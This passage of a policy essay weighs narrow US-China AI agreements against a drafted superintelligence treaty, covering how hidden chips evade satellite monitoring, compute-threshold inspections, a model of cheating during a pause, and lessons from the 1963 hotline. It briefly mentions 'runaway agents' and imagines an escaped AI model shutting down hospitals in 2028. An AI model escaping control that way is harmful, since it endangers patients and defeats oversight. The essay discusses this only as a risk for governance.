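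Hidden chips are the main weakness. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is recognisable in satellite images. With 1,000 chips, a data centre's cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

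Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide computing sites. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

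Monitoring built into the chips might eventually help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such methods as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

R Street's claim is therefore too strong for large data centres and about right for small ones. R Street is also right that computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips every year, whereas a battleship's tonnage stays the same.

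### A treaty instead of a first step

Other critics think the narrow steps are far too small. Before Xi's September visit, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an article in the Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong treaty to end the race. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, and want to halt progress towards it for as long as safety research needs, possibly decades.

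Their draft sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that predates the draft, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft's limit is below what companies had already done. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10²³ operations.

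Within 120 days, governments would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open its site to monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a larger site. With only 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would monitor the sites with cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check the operator's account. If they still couldn't be sure, the chips would have to be switched off. The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council in which each had a veto.

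The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable, because a limit on computing power would not stay effective without such a ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. After five years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹, and its developer would no longer need permission.

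Inspectors would find research harder to check than chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers both this shortage of experts and the likelihood that AI will take over research, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to interview.

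Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up America's lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that no government is ready to sign it, so they sketch a possible route in stages. The two presidents would first make a joint declaration that builds on Lima, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on vital infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure channels, with yearly confidential reports on important systems and advance notice of large training runs, and would negotiate limits only after that.

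Even the most ambitious plan thus begins with narrow steps, but governments can't wait indefinitely for trust to develop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. If the rival cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the same secret effort would take less than six months. As the leader's time to respond shrinks, it has to pay for closer monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last almost 32 months.

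These figures come from assumptions that Gan chose for illustration, and the model counts time only from the start of the pause. But in the same model, a rival that matched the leader's computing power while still six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So if China closed the gap in chips while diplomats were slowly building trust, they might face a harder agreement at the end. Better monitoring technology, which also takes time to develop, could offset this.

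### What followed the 1963 hotline

People who argue that narrow agreements lead to larger ones usually cite the nuclear hotline. The United States proposed it to the Soviet Union in December 1962, and the two governments signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. The Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, calls it "the initial exception to the Cold War arms control stalemate". In August 1963 the two governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Later agreements froze the number of missile launchers in 1972, banned a class of missiles in 1987 and cut long-range nuclear forces in 1991.

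The hotline did little to bring about the test ban. The Soviet Union had proposed a separate ban on testing in 1955, and public fear of radioactive fallout kept up the pressure for one, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009). Officials first used the line in a crisis in 1967, as *In case of emergency the Washington Moscow hotline turns 50* recounts, so they had no such experience to draw on when they negotiated the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 better explains both agreements. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, note that the two governments negotiated the treaty only months after they had come close to nuclear war.

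The growing ability to check compliance probably mattered more to the later treaties than the earlier treaties did. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. By 1972, governments could count missile launchers by satellite. Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors stayed outside missile factories but could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and the 1991 treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, according to Scher and colleagues. Both the 1987 and 1991 treaties required much more trust, but inspectors also needed a clear idea of what to look for.

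The Cold War record does support a weaker version of the gradualist claim. After eight years of argument over a test ban, the American and Soviet governments knew the options and each other's objections. When a crisis finally made their leaders want a treaty, negotiators in Moscow finished the text in under two weeks. The earlier talks had not persuaded the leaders to seek a treaty, but did let them conclude one quickly.

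### From Lima to Shenzhen

The AI talks have a shorter record. After the Lima statement of November 2024, the two governments announced no further agreement on AI until May 2026. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* listed possible measures, including talks on military AI, but no such talks began that year.

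There is little evidence that the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 grew out of the Lima statement, although it covers more military decisions. Trump had replaced Biden, and different officials ran the talks. Bessent presented the understanding as an achievement of Trump's trip, and AsiaOne's report of his interview doesn't mention Lima. Both governments might have supported human involvement in military decisions even without Lima. At most, Lima had shown that a president could agree to a sentence on the subject without much trouble at home.

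Because of the gap, the two governments had no channel ready for discussing Mythos when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and the people who had run the Geneva talks were gone. More than five months passed before the trade delegations held their AI session in New York. A working group that had met throughout 2025 might have taken up Mythos within weeks, but only if both governments had wanted it to.

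### Five tests for a first step

A government can announce a step in an afternoon, so the announcement shows little. Five questions are more useful.

| | Geneva talks, 2024 | Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it staffed? | For one meeting; the American envoy's post then disappeared | Leaders named, but no public list of technical staff |
| Is it used? | One round | One session in New York; no known use of the channel |
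| Does it survive a change of government? | No | Not yet tested |
| Does it add topics? | Unclear, as officials negotiated the Lima statement separately | Partly: Bessent added runaway agents, then testing |
| Does it change conduct? | No visible change | No visible change |

Staffing is the best early sign of whether a narrow first step will lead to larger ones, and the easiest to check. If the two governments named people whose job is testing AI models, they would be preparing to do more than issue general statements.

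An emergency line may go unused because there has been no emergency. The nuclear hotline was first officially used in a crisis four years after it was set up, so a year without emergency use of the AI channel would not show whether it works. Test messages are better evidence because officials can send them at any time.

The American government will change by January 2029. Washington and Moscow kept their hotline through many changes of leader and signed further agreements on it in 1971 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*. The AI dialogue may be tested sooner if the tariff truce breaks down, since the same people run both.

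Added topics are weaker evidence that narrow first steps lead to larger ones when only one side announces them. The reports that runaway agents and testing were added come from Bessent's speeches and interviews, and the Chinese readouts don't confirm that Beijing accepted either topic.

Changes in behavior matter most, but they are hard to trace to the talks. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models after the incidents of July 2026, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. No agreement between governments made them pause. Crediting the talks would require more specific evidence, such as a laboratory adopting a test its Chinese counterparts described, or one government warning the other of an accident it could have kept quiet.

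### When a weak step replaces a stronger one

A small agreement can also do harm if it takes the place of a better one. Leaders who have announced an incident line can tell a worried public that they have dealt with the danger. Officials who spend a year on message formats have less time to work on limits. The 1963 test ban may have had this effect. Once the superpowers moved their tests underground, people had less fallout to fear and less reason to protest, but the arms race continued.

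The reply is that a weak step can replace a stronger one only if the stronger one was achievable. In September 2026 it wasn't, because Trump had rejected a slowdown before he agreed to the incident channel, and Scher and colleagues had already conceded that the political will for their treaty didn't exist. Refusing the channel would probably have left the two countries with neither the channel nor a stronger agreement.

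That answer may not stay true for long. Suppose an escaped model shuts down hospitals in several countries in 2028, and voters demand limits on what companies may build. A president who doesn't want limits could then point to the incident channel and promise to improve it instead, which would make the weak step an obstacle to a stronger one.

Supporters of a first step can reduce this danger, though only partly, by stating publicly what the step doesn't cover and what should come next. In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the parties promised to keep negotiating towards an end to all nuclear tests, but governments didn't complete a treaty banning them until 1996. The Washington texts of September 2026 promise less. They set a time for the next exchange on AI, but name no further step and don't require either government to report what the exchange achieved.
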